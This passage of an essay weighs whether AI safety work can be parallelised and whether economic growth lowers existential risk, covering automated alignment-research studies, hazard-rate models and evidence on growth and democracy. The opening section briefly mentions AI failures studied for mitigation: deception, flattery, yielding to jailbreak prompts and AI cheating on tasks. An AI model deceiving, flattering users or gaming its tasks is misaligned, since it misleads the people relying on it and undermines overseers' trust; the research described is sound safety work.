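Most published safety research is very different from the theory Yudkowsky had in mind. From 2019 to 2026, the three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety, including 657 on interpretability and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Only 27 were on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and reasoning that comes closest to his plan. Most of the field now runs experiments on existing models, which many teams can do at once.

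AI systems can also do some of this work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, which imitates people having to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. They scored the results on a scale from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97.

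Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They made faster progress when each started from a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they settled on a few similar ideas, so adding agents doesn't automatically add new lines of research.

A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more kinds of failure, ten in all, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen.

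Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and because each winning method was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Still, the agents cost far less per hour, at about $4 each, not counting the hardware for training, compared with $150 for a researcher. A full search by five agents cost at most about $960, while a single human idea, which took up to eight hours, could cost $1,200.

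Yudkowsky's premise that safety work must proceed in sequence no longer holds for problems with a clear score. Funders can now pay for this kind of research to be done in parallel, much as they can for capability research.

### What still has to happen in sequence

Many important safety problems have no clear measure of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that capability researchers can usually test a model, see how well it does and adjust the training. Safety researchers want to know whether a model will behave well in situations where bad behavior would be disastrous, but they can't safely test it in those situations. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply, which people often do badly. Other sciences correct their mistakes by trying again,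 but a mistaken judgment here could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

More parallel work doesn't necessarily help with this. Suppose ten checks each have an even chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All ten miss it about once in a thousand cases if the checks are independent, but half the time if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to have more errors in common than research by people, because the agents share training data and are often the same model. A thousand copies may therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand separate researchers would.

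Automated safety research, in their account, also has to happen in sequence, because each generation of AI helps people assess the next. An error at one stage can carry over into all the later ones, and researchers can't finish checking the fifth generation before the fourth exists. Developers build the models in the same order, so the sequence hurts safety only if checking a generation takes longer than building its successor. Chen and colleagues warn that this could happen. Their agents tested each idea with about half an hour of training, but some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days.

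The evidence on human guidance fits this division. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, but people had already chosen the failures and the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents whose job was to create new tests, and found that humans were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents could not adequately locate where an AI had cheated on its task. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from proposing and running experiments to designing good measures of success.

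Yudkowsky's premise thus holds for a smaller part of the field, but that part can still limit how quickly the research finishes. Suppose safety research would take ten years, with seven for problems that have a clear score and three for judgments that must be made in sequence. If agents do the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 3.7 years, and even if they do it instantly, the research still takes three years.

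### Computing power and access to strong models

The premise that unsafe AI gains more from computing power has held up better, although the difference is smaller than it looked in 2013. Much of the progress in capabilities has come from developers' rapidly growing training runs, and safety experiments are small in comparison. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, each method had a single chip for about 30 minutes. But the agents that invented the methods ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which would not exist without enormous amounts of computing power. With less computing power, these automated safety researchers would have arrived later.

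Safety research also needs strong models to study. One of the best methods that Wen and colleagues' agents developed scored 0.78 on the small models it was developed for. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but the result is a reason to doubt that work on small models automatically carries over to stronger ones.

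In a more encouraging trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid the same ten failures. After about 60 hours, the early version reached a safety score of 65 percent, against 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The trial measured only those ten failures, and it depended on Anthropic supplying an unfinished model that outsiders could not get.

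A year of delay therefore helps safety research more when strong models already exist and researchers can use them. An extra year now would give many more people, and their AI agents, time to examine systems that resemble the dangerous ones, whereas an extra year in 2013 would have given a few theorists more time to think.

### How fast the field has grown

Yudkowsky claimed that the safety movement was growing faster than the economy, and this has clearly remained true. About 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 did in 2025. These figures cover organizations known for such work and leave out many academics. Since 2010, the number of full-time safety workers has grown by about 21 percent a year, while the world economy has grown by about 3 percent.

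Published research has grown even faster. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025, roughly doubling every year. In 2026, they had accepted 999 with one conference still to come. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so what counts as a safety paper is somewhat arbitrary, but no plausible definition would remove so large an increase.

Dai's example assumed ten units of other AI work for every unit of safety work. The ratio of papers was about 300 to 1 in 2019 and 11 to 1 in 2026. Papers are a poor measure of effort, since AI companies publish only part of their work and spend far more on computing power than the whole safety field spends on everything. Even so, the assumption that both kinds of work grow at the same rate was wrong for published research.

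Cotton-Barratt noticed that Yudkowsky wrote as if the people then working on safety would do much of the safety work ever done. Cotton-Barratt expected many more people to join before powerful AI arrived, and they did. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had a known link to a safety organization or funder. Most of the growth now comes from outside the movement Yudkowsky was counting on.

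General prosperity can't explain much of the safety field's growth. With an elasticity of one, an economy that grows by 3 percent a year adds 3 percent a year to the field. But the number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, without an economic boom that could account for it. The likelier cause is that AI systems had become impressive enough to worry people. If so, part of the field's growth depends on progress in AI rather than the passage of time, and if strong models had arrived more slowly, the researchers who came to study them would have arrived later too.

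The concentration of funding is another reason to doubt that the field closely follows the economy. Papers credit the foundation Open Philanthropy 120 times, and no other philanthropic funder more than 10 times. A decision by one foundation could therefore change the amount of safety research more than several years of ordinary growth would. This concentration would also make Cotton-Barratt's elasticity very hard to estimate, because the data would largely reflect one donor's choices.

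Slower growth gives safety researchers more time, but adds very little to the period when time is most useful. If AI spending doubles every year, economic growth that is one percentage point slower lengthens each stage of AI development by about 1.4 percent. If strong automated researchers would otherwise arrive two years before AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the slower growth would add ten days to that period. A developer that held back a finished model for a month of testing would give researchers three times as much extra time with that model.

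## Whether richer societies buy enough safety to lower the risk

A decade of faster growth brings powerful AI forward by only a few weeks, but it also makes people richer, and richer people generally pay more to avoid danger. If governments behave the same way, growth could lower AI risk by making them more willing to give up income for safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner presented the best-known model of this idea in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a draft he wrote as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the version he published in 2020, existential risk first rises with wealth and later falls because richer people pay more for safety. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a curve of the same shape for income inequality. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy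 itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Philip Trammell, the economist who supervised the draft, later rewrote the model with Aschenbrenner.

### Why moving faster can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world that has no safety policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which includes vaccines as well as engineered viruses. Civilization passes through every level once, and a level that lasts half as long adds half as much to cumulative risk. Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk over the whole of history. But it may also bring a more dangerous level sooner, so people living at the time could see the yearly danger rise and conclude that growth was making them less safe.

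In this argument, faster progress reduces cumulative risk if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero fast enough to keep that risk finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the end, and faster progress can't make it more certain. For example, a hazard rate stuck at 0.1 percent a year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost none of surviving ten thousand. Permanently halting technology would also make catastrophe certain eventually, unless the current level were perfectly safe. Going back to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard rate for a while, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

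Economic growth can lower the risk only if the progress is permanent. A boom that raises technology or output for a few years and then reverses can add risk, because the world spends time at a more dangerous level and still has to pass through all the later ones.

So far, the model includes no reason for more advanced technology to become safer. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, people who want to speed it up have to hope that the trend will reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can pay for safety.

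### How the planner chooses

The government in the model is a single planner for the whole world. Technology level A is the most that people could consume if they ignored all danger. The planner lets them consume a fraction x of it, so consumption is C = A × x. The rest goes to safety, either as direct spending or as income lost to bans and regulations. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = D × A^α × x^β.

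The constant D sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α is the percentage by which the hazard rate rises when technology advances by 1 percent and x stays the same, and β is the percentage by which it falls when the planner cuts x by 1 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α to 1 and β to 2 in their simulation. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If the planner also halves x, consumption stays the same and the hazard rate halves, because 2 × (1/2)^2 = 1/2. This works only because β is greater than α. Otherwise, the planner could not keep lowering the hazard rate without reducing consumption toward zero.

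The planner is more willing to pay for safety when society is richer, for two reasons. Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot, and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ, which is 2 if γ is 1 and about 2.8 if γ is 1.5.

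Cutting consumption by 1 percent costs the planner 0.01 × C^(1−γ) in welfare. It also lowers the hazard rate by β percent, which is worth 0.01 × β × hazard rate × V, where V is the value the planner puts on humanity's future. The planner keeps buying safety until the two are equal, so

hazard rate = C^(1−γ) / (β × V).

While technology is primitive, even the first sacrifice isn't worth making, so the planner makes none and sets x to 1. The hazard rate then rises as technology advances. Later the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard rate begins to fall.

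Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite depends on γ. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so V approaches a ceiling as consumption keeps growing. The hazard rate then falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and cumulative risk stays finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Cumulative risk then grows without limit, so catastrophe eventually happens. If γ is below 1, people keep valuing extra consumption so much that the hazard rate settles at a constant level, and faster growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy.

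Long-run survival therefore requires γ to be above 1. Most macroeconomic estimates are above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. Those estimates come from ordinary choices about saving, work and personal risk, so applying them to the end of civilization is a large extrapolation.

### What the simulation implies

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats its 75th year as the present. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at the same rate. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks at a little under 0.2 percent about 25 years from now. In this simulation, the ten-year leap raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

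All of those 0.7 points come from the leap skipping ten years of unprotected danger, not from extra safety spending. The planner in the simulation spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this delay is an unappealing feature. It disappears if the first dollars spent on safety are extremely effective, because spending then begins while the hazard rate is still rising.

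Raising growth by half a percentage point for ten years has a smaller effect. If all the extra growth came from better technology, it would amount to a leap of about two and a half years and raise the chance of survival by roughly 0.16 percentage points.

Even after the planner starts spending on safety, the hazard rate falls slowly. In the long run, technology grows by 2 percent a year and consumption by 0.8 percent, while the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 percent a year and so takes more than 170 years to halve. Over nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the hazard rate peaks, spread across centuries.

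That timescale is a serious problem for applying the model to AI. When Aschenbrenner posted the draft, one reader asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think in decades. Another answered that different parameters could shorten the timescale, but conceded that the long-term benefits would never arrive if AI came within 50 to 100 years. Many forecasters now expect powerful AI much sooner than that. If the curve takes centuries to come down, extra growth over the next few years can't move the world far along it.

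In the simulation, once the planner is spending on safety, 10 percent better technology lowers the hazard rate by about 2 percent. Cutting the planner's discount rate by a tenth, from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, lowers the hazard rate by about 8 percent. Both changes make the planner give up a similar share of consumption, but better technology also brings more danger, which cancels most of the gain. So even in a model designed to study growth, the weight governments give to the future matters more than growth does.

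### When safety follows the calendar

Everything so far assumes that safety policy responds to wealth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, safety improves on a fixed timetable instead:

hazard rate = A / (1 + t)^2.

Let technology grow as A = (1 + t)^k, where a higher k means faster growth. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2). Its sum over all future time is finite if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

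With k at 0.5, technology grows about tenfold in a century. The hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5), cumulative risk adds up to 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. With k at 1.5, technology grows about a thousandfold in a century. The hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5), and cumulative risk after T years is

2 × (√(1 + T) − 1),

which rises without limit, so the chance of long-run survival is zero. The yearly danger still falls in this faster world, but not quickly enough.

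The faster world's zero chance of survival applies to an infinite future and is no reason for alarm about the next decade. If the hazard rates in both worlds were a hundred times lower, the slower world would have a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. The faster one would have an 83 percent chance of surviving a century and a 54 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Faster growth is still much worse, but most of the harm comes late.

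Yudkowsky's argument about sequential safety research resembles this example. Treaties and laws may also take a certain number of years to negotiate, however rich the countries are, but safety budgets can rise with income.

Real safety policy probably lies between the counterexample and the perfect planner. Over a century, a richer society has time to elect different governments and build new agencies. Over three years, the progress of laws and treaties may depend almost entirely on how much time has passed, however fast the economy grows. This makes the counterexample more relevant to AI than to slower dangers such as climate change.

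### Danger from developing new technology

The model so far contains only state risk. To include transition risk, which comes from developing something new, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well:

hazard rate = D × A^α × (speed of progress)^ζ × x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how much more dangerous each year becomes when progress speeds up. If progress doubles in speed and policy stays the same, the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high. But the world gets through each stage in half the time, so the total risk for that stage is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

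If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel, as when each experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster. Speed lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, perhaps because people can't keep track of many dangerous experiments at once.

A planner who responds to the danger shifts this threshold. Once the planner has begun paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below

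1 + β / (γ − 1),

which equals 5 with the simulation's numbers. The table shows what happens to the risk from a given stage when progress doubles in speed.

| ζ | Policy fixed | Planner responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 29% | falls 46% |
| 1 | unchanged | falls 43% |
| 1.5 | rises 41% | falls 38% |

In the middle row, doubling the speed would by itself double the yearly hazard, but the planner responds by spending more on safety, so the yearly hazard rises by only about 15 percent. Because the stage lasts half as long, the total hazard over the stage falls by 43 percent.

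This result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases, for example, costs the same whether it protects against one risky experiment or ten. Safety equipment that every laboratory needs and tests that developers must repeat for each new AI model don't have this advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their treatment of transition risk is far from thorough. The threshold also stays at 1, rather than the higher value, until the planner starts paying for safety, which is still 25 years away in their simulation.

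In their newest version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. In a passage from this version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they explain that the safest rate can be finite if running more experiments at once makes each more dangerous. It remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. The simulation figures above come from the December 2024 version.

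The newsletter concludes that slowing down is safer only under extremely narrow conditions, but the safest growth rate can be positive and still be tiny. Suppose ζ is 2, policy is fixed, and state risk doesn't depend on speed. For a given amount of progress, state risk is then inversely proportional to the growth rate and transition risk is proportional to it, so the total is lowest when the two are equal. If they are equal at 2 percent growth, 2 percent is the safest rate. If transition risk is a hundred times as large as state risk at 2 percent growth, the safest rate is 0.2 percent. For AI, the result therefore depends on the split between the two risks, which has not been measured.

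Part of the disagreement about stopping growth comes from the same uncertainty. A reader of the 2019 draft used Toby Ord's estimates to suggest that a halt could cut the risk from human activities over the next century from about 19 percent to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that don't exist yet. He said that today's hazard might be 1 percent a century and that a halt might lower it to 0.8 percent. The reader's estimate included the dangers avoided by never developing AI and other risky technologies, while Trammell counted only the immediate change.

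*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to the takeoff period, the interval between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Its scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, with the hazard divided equally between the two kinds of risk. If every stage took twice as long and nobody learned anything extra about safety, state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88 percent. But safety knowledge in the scenario grows each month, and a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance to 40 percent. Both the 75 and the 40 percent figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so we can't learn from the scenario how much a pause would really improve safety.

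### When Jones would stop

The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for growth. In an earlier model from 2016, each new technology carries a chance of disaster, and a society that gets rich enough may do best to stop inventing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the more elaborate model in the same 2016 paper doesn't imply that growth is bad, only that safety research is more valuable and competes with it for the same inventors.

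Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. The figures here come from the working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Jones made up these numbers to illustrate the trade-off. People should keep using the AI until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly chance of extinction.

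The right side is 10 / 1 = 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. People should therefore continue until they are rich enough for the left side to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, which means the same as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the chance of extinction is 4 percent. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side is only 5, and they should never start.

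Jones also considers a single gamble taken when people first adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk, because consumption can improve anyone's life only so much. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk, since people then weigh one chance of dying against another. With γ at 2, a risk of 5 or 10 percent, the AI researchers' median estimates, would be too high to accept if AI brought only faster growth, but acceptable if AI also halved the death rate.

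Jones's formula gives a rough measure of how much more cautious a society would become as it got richer. With γ at 2 and a year of life worth 6 times yearly consumption, Americans today should tolerate a yearly chance of extinction of up to 10 / 6, or 1.67 percent, in return for 10 percent growth. If they were 10 percent richer, a year of life would be worth 6.7 times yearly consumption, and the limit would fall to 1.49 percent. A decade of faster growth would thus make people about a tenth less tolerant of the danger. By the same logic, people in poor countries have more reason to accept the risk than people in rich ones, so growth in poor countries might increase caution more than growth in rich ones.

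A society that follows Jones's rule may still accept a lot of danger. The rule gives the best trade-off for people who value both consumption and survival, and they may reasonably accept a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones also leaves out spending on AI safety and the option of waiting until AI becomes safer. The rule treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse and would set the limits lower.

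### Rival states and imperfect policy

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that Aschenbrenner's model assumes away almost the entire problem by having a single planner choose for all of humanity. Such a planner would never buy nuclear weapons to use in a war, would have prepared for COVID-19 after earlier coronavirus outbreaks, and would spend far more on AI safety. Real countries get only part of the benefit when they make the world safer, and politicians care about their next term. If countries fear conquest, Shulman argued, they will keep building dangerous weapons however rich they become. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* includes his objection, which applies equally to the later version.

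The model can account for part of this objection. Suppose governments behave like the planner but count only a quarter of the benefit of safety, because the rest goes to foreigners. With the simulation's numbers, once they begin paying for safety, the hazard rate is about three times what it would be under the planner at the same level of technology. It still falls as they get richer, so the Kuznets curve remains. But technology would have to become 256 times as advanced to bring the hazard rate down to what it would have been under the planner at the original level of technology, which would take about 280 years at 2 percent growth. An agreement that made governments count the whole benefit would lower the hazard rate by the same amount immediately.

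A defender of the model could say that neglect of future generations is a bigger failure than neglect of foreigners. Most of what a catastrophe would destroy lies in the future, and even a purely selfish country would spend far more on safety if it cared about its own distant descendants. But rivalry between countries is a worse problem than neglect. Countries that care about the distant future may also care more about who controls it, so the prospect of a rich future, which makes the model's planner more cautious, could lead competing governments to accept more danger to stop a rival from winning.

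Competition between companies can also keep greater wealth from leading to more caution. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise accepts the Kuznets curve only if no obstacle, such as a lack of coordination, prevents people from acting on the danger.

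The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection, described in *Summary: High risk, low reward*. In the 2020 model, risk comes from consumption, so a society can make itself safer by consuming less and spending more on protection. Thorstad argues that the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. If so, rich people's willingness to give up consumption for safety is not a strong reason to expect the danger to fall.

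Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe they answer this criticism with a rewritten model, in which the hazard rate rises directly with technology and the Kuznets curve still appears. Linking danger to what people do with technology is also defensible, since a nuclear weapon design destroys nothing until someone builds the weapon. But the new model still assumes that β is greater than α, so that giving up enough consumption can always outweigh the danger from better technology. Thorstad's doubt applies to that assumption too. If a small group could one day cause a catastrophe with a copied AI model and a few cheap computers, restricting everyone else's consumption might do very little.

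There is also no reason for α and β to stay constant. Safety measures might become much more powerful once reliable AI systems can monitor dangerous ones, which would make estimates from past data too pessimistic. A new weapon could just as easily make those estimates too optimistic. The order in which technologies arrive also matters, and a single index of technology can't represent it. The idea that richer people would want to spend more on survival is more robust than any of the model's numbers, because it doesn't depend on the exact formula for the hazard rate.

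Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves caution that actual policy may be far from optimal. They cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend much too little on preventing catastrophes, even by the standards they use for other policies. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar in every million of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total, because it leaves out the income societies give up through regulation and the spending on smaller disasters that also protects against larger ones.

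They also warn against reading their result as a case for leaving technology unregulated. In their model, growth makes the world safer partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. Pursuing faster growth while rejecting limits on AI would remove one of the main reasons to expect growth to help.

They conclude that slower growth is safer only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of wealth. That condition is hard to meet over centuries, since governments have many chances to correct their mistakes, but with AI the failure may need to last only a few years.

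## Whether economic growth improves politics and international relations

If a few years of bad policy could cause a catastrophe, growth might help by making bad policy less likely. People who feel prosperous may be more tolerant, patient and willing to cooperate with foreigners, so their governments may handle a dangerous technology better. Christiano relied partly on this idea when he argued that wars speed up less than growth does.

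Growth can lower AI risk in this way only if it changes attitudes or institutions and those changes affect government decisions about AI before powerful AI arrives. Most of the evidence is about whether growth makes countries more democratic or more peaceful, which is only part of the argument.

### Friedman's case for growth

Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007). He argues that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them, and that satisfaction from one comparison can partly replace satisfaction from the other. Someone who lives much better than their parents did cares less about staying ahead of the neighbors, and so has less reason to resent immigrants or begrudge help to the poor. When incomes stagnate, people can feel successful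 only by doing better than others.

On this theory, the benefits come from growth rather than wealth, because people get used to any level of income. A rich country that stops growing puts its democratic values at risk, and a poor country that grows quickly can become freer long before it is rich. The gains also have to reach most people. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, a talk about his book of the same name, Friedman (2005) pointed out that the median American income had fallen for five years in a row although the economy was fairly strong. By the same reasoning, an AI boom that raised profits and share prices but not most people's incomes wouldn't help.

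Friedman's evidence is mainly historical. Americans turned violently against immigrants in the 1850s, and again during the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s. They became more welcoming when growth returned after 1900, but passed harsh immigration quotas in the 1920s, which they repealed in 1965 during a long expansion. In Germany, the Nazi Party won only 2.8 percent of the vote in 1928, before the Depression.

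Friedman acknowledges exceptions, such as the Depression, when American democracy grew stronger, perhaps because hardship was so widespread that people felt they were all in it together. An audience member at the talk offered another, the Indian state of Gujarat, where incomes rose quickly while hostility to Muslims was intense. Friedman replied that the economy is never the only influence, and that war in particular has often halted reform.

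A bigger weakness is that the theory leaves so much choice over which years to compare that a historian can find a suitable boom or slump near almost any reform. Friedman says the theory concerns changes over ten or fifteen years, or a generation, and not business cycles. Yet the essay attributes the quota laws of 1921 and 1924 to two downturns just after the First World War.

If Friedman is right about the timescale, growth over the next few years can't do much before powerful AI arrives. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people are 35 percent richer after fifteen years. If growth rises to 3 percent for the last three of those years, they are 39 percent richer. Such a small difference seems unlikely to make a country noticeably more tolerant.

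Friedman also forecast that if China kept growing as fast as it had since about 1980, political liberalization would begin "within our lifetimes". The forecast could still come true, but twenty years later China remains a one-party state. *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the countries where authoritarian rule became stronger as the economy grew. Even if Friedman turns out to be right, liberalization will have taken longer than many forecasters expect powerful AI to take.

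### Does income make countries democratic?

Most rich countries are democracies, and many political scientists concluded that wealth causes democracy. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Income and Democracy*, using data on 150 countries from 1960 to 2000. They scored each country's political rights from 0 to 1 and measured how well income predicted the score five years later, given the current score. In the simplest comparison, a country that was 10 percent richer scored less than 0.007 higher after five years and about 0.024 higher in the long run, while the gap between the United States and Colombia was 0.5.

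Even this small effect disappeared when the economists allowed for permanent differences between countries. This stricter test checks whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it gets richer, rather than whether it is poorer and less democratic than the United States. The coefficient on income fell from 0.072 to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, which makes it indistinguishable from zero. The economists also found no effect from changes in income that came from past saving or the fortunes of trading partners. They suggest that over the past 500 years some countries took a path that led to both prosperity and democracy, without either necessarily causing the other.

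Gundlach and Paldam (2008), in a reply also titled *Income and Democracy*, objected that the test was bound to fail because adjusting for each country, each period and past democracy leaves almost no variation for income to explain. Without the adjustment for periods, they estimated a long-run coefficient between 0.2 and 0.24. However, omitting it also credits income with every worldwide wave of democracy, including the one that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union.

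This dispute matters a great deal for the history of democracy but very little for AI risk, because both estimated effects are small. The extra 10 percent of income from a decade of faster growth eventually raises a country's score by about 0.02 on Gundlach and Paldam's estimate, and by roughly zero on the estimate they criticize.

Treisman (2020) reviews the debate in *Economic Development and Democracy* and finds that whether growth leads to democracy depends on how long one waits. The table shows how much more likely an authoritarian country is to start holding competitive elections when its income is higher. Treisman estimated the effect of a tenfold difference in income, and the last column scales this down to a 10 percent difference.

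| Time allowed for the change | Ten times richer | 10 percent richer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 points | 0.06 points |
| 5 years | 10 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 years | 37 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 years | 69 points | 2.9 points |

The one-year and five-year estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Treisman explains the delay by arguing that wealth makes a country ready for democracy, but the change itself needs a trigger, usually the departure of a leader. A trigger is unlikely in any one year, but over twenty years most countries have one. The wait starts only after the country has become richer, so a decade of faster growth in China would mostly affect its politics in the decades after that.

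Averages across all countries may also hide opposite effects. Debowicz and colleagues find that higher incomes reduce political rights in poor countries, where people respond to better wages by working more and protesting less, and increase them in rich ones. In a linear model of the same data, the two effects cancel and income seems not to matter. But *Income and Democracy: Revisiting the Evidence* finds almost the reverse, a positive effect in poor countries that vanishes in rich ones. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* finds that the effect differs between former colonies and other countries, and also varies among the former colonies. These results are too inconsistent to say with much confidence how extra income affects politics in a rich country.

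### Does democracy make countries rich?

Wealth and democracy are probably correlated partly because democracy causes growth. Earlier research on this effect found "at best weak results", according to Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019). In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) found a much larger effect, with countries that become democratic ending up with about 20 percent higher output per person. They write in a summary for ProMarket (2018) that this gain builds up over roughly thirty years, which works out at about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year.

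*Democracy Does Cause Growth* mainly compares countries before and after they become democratic, while allowing for the path that output was already on. It gets similar results when it uses waves of democracy in neighboring countries to predict which countries will change. It also reports similar effects in richer and poorer countries, and these effects apparently arise because democracies invest more in capital, schooling and health. The question isn't settled, since Treisman cites work by the political scientist Carles Boix in which income predicts later democracy but democracy doesn't predict later growth.

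If democracy raises growth, fast growth is partly a sign of good institutions. So if growing countries handle dangerous technologies well, the cause may be their institutions rather than their growth. In that case, raising growth by some other means, such as a tax cut or an oil discovery, wouldn't bring the same benefit.

### Do falls in growth cause wars?

War damages economies, so a correlation between slow growth and conflict can't show which causes which. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used rainfall to isolate the effect of growth on conflict. In much of Africa most households live off rain-fed farming, so drought cuts incomes, and civil wars don't cause droughts. In 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, a five-percentage-point fall in growth made civil conflict about 50% more likely in the following year. Miguel, summarizing the work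 in NBER's *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, puts the increase at up to 10 percentage points and says that stronger democratic institutions did not weaken the effect much.

Ciccone, in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, challenged how the original paper used rainfall data. The paper measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next, but rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year, so it can drop sharply after a very wet year without any drought. Ciccone found that the paper's result came from conflicts that followed unusually wet years, which one would not expect if drought and poverty were the cause.

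Even if the original finding is right, it concerns a different kind of loss than the one slower growth causes. *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* (Ciccone, 2011) treats the income lost to bad rainfall as temporary. A poor harvest may push desperate people into an armed group for a season, whereas a decade of slightly slower growth leaves a country a little poorer permanently.

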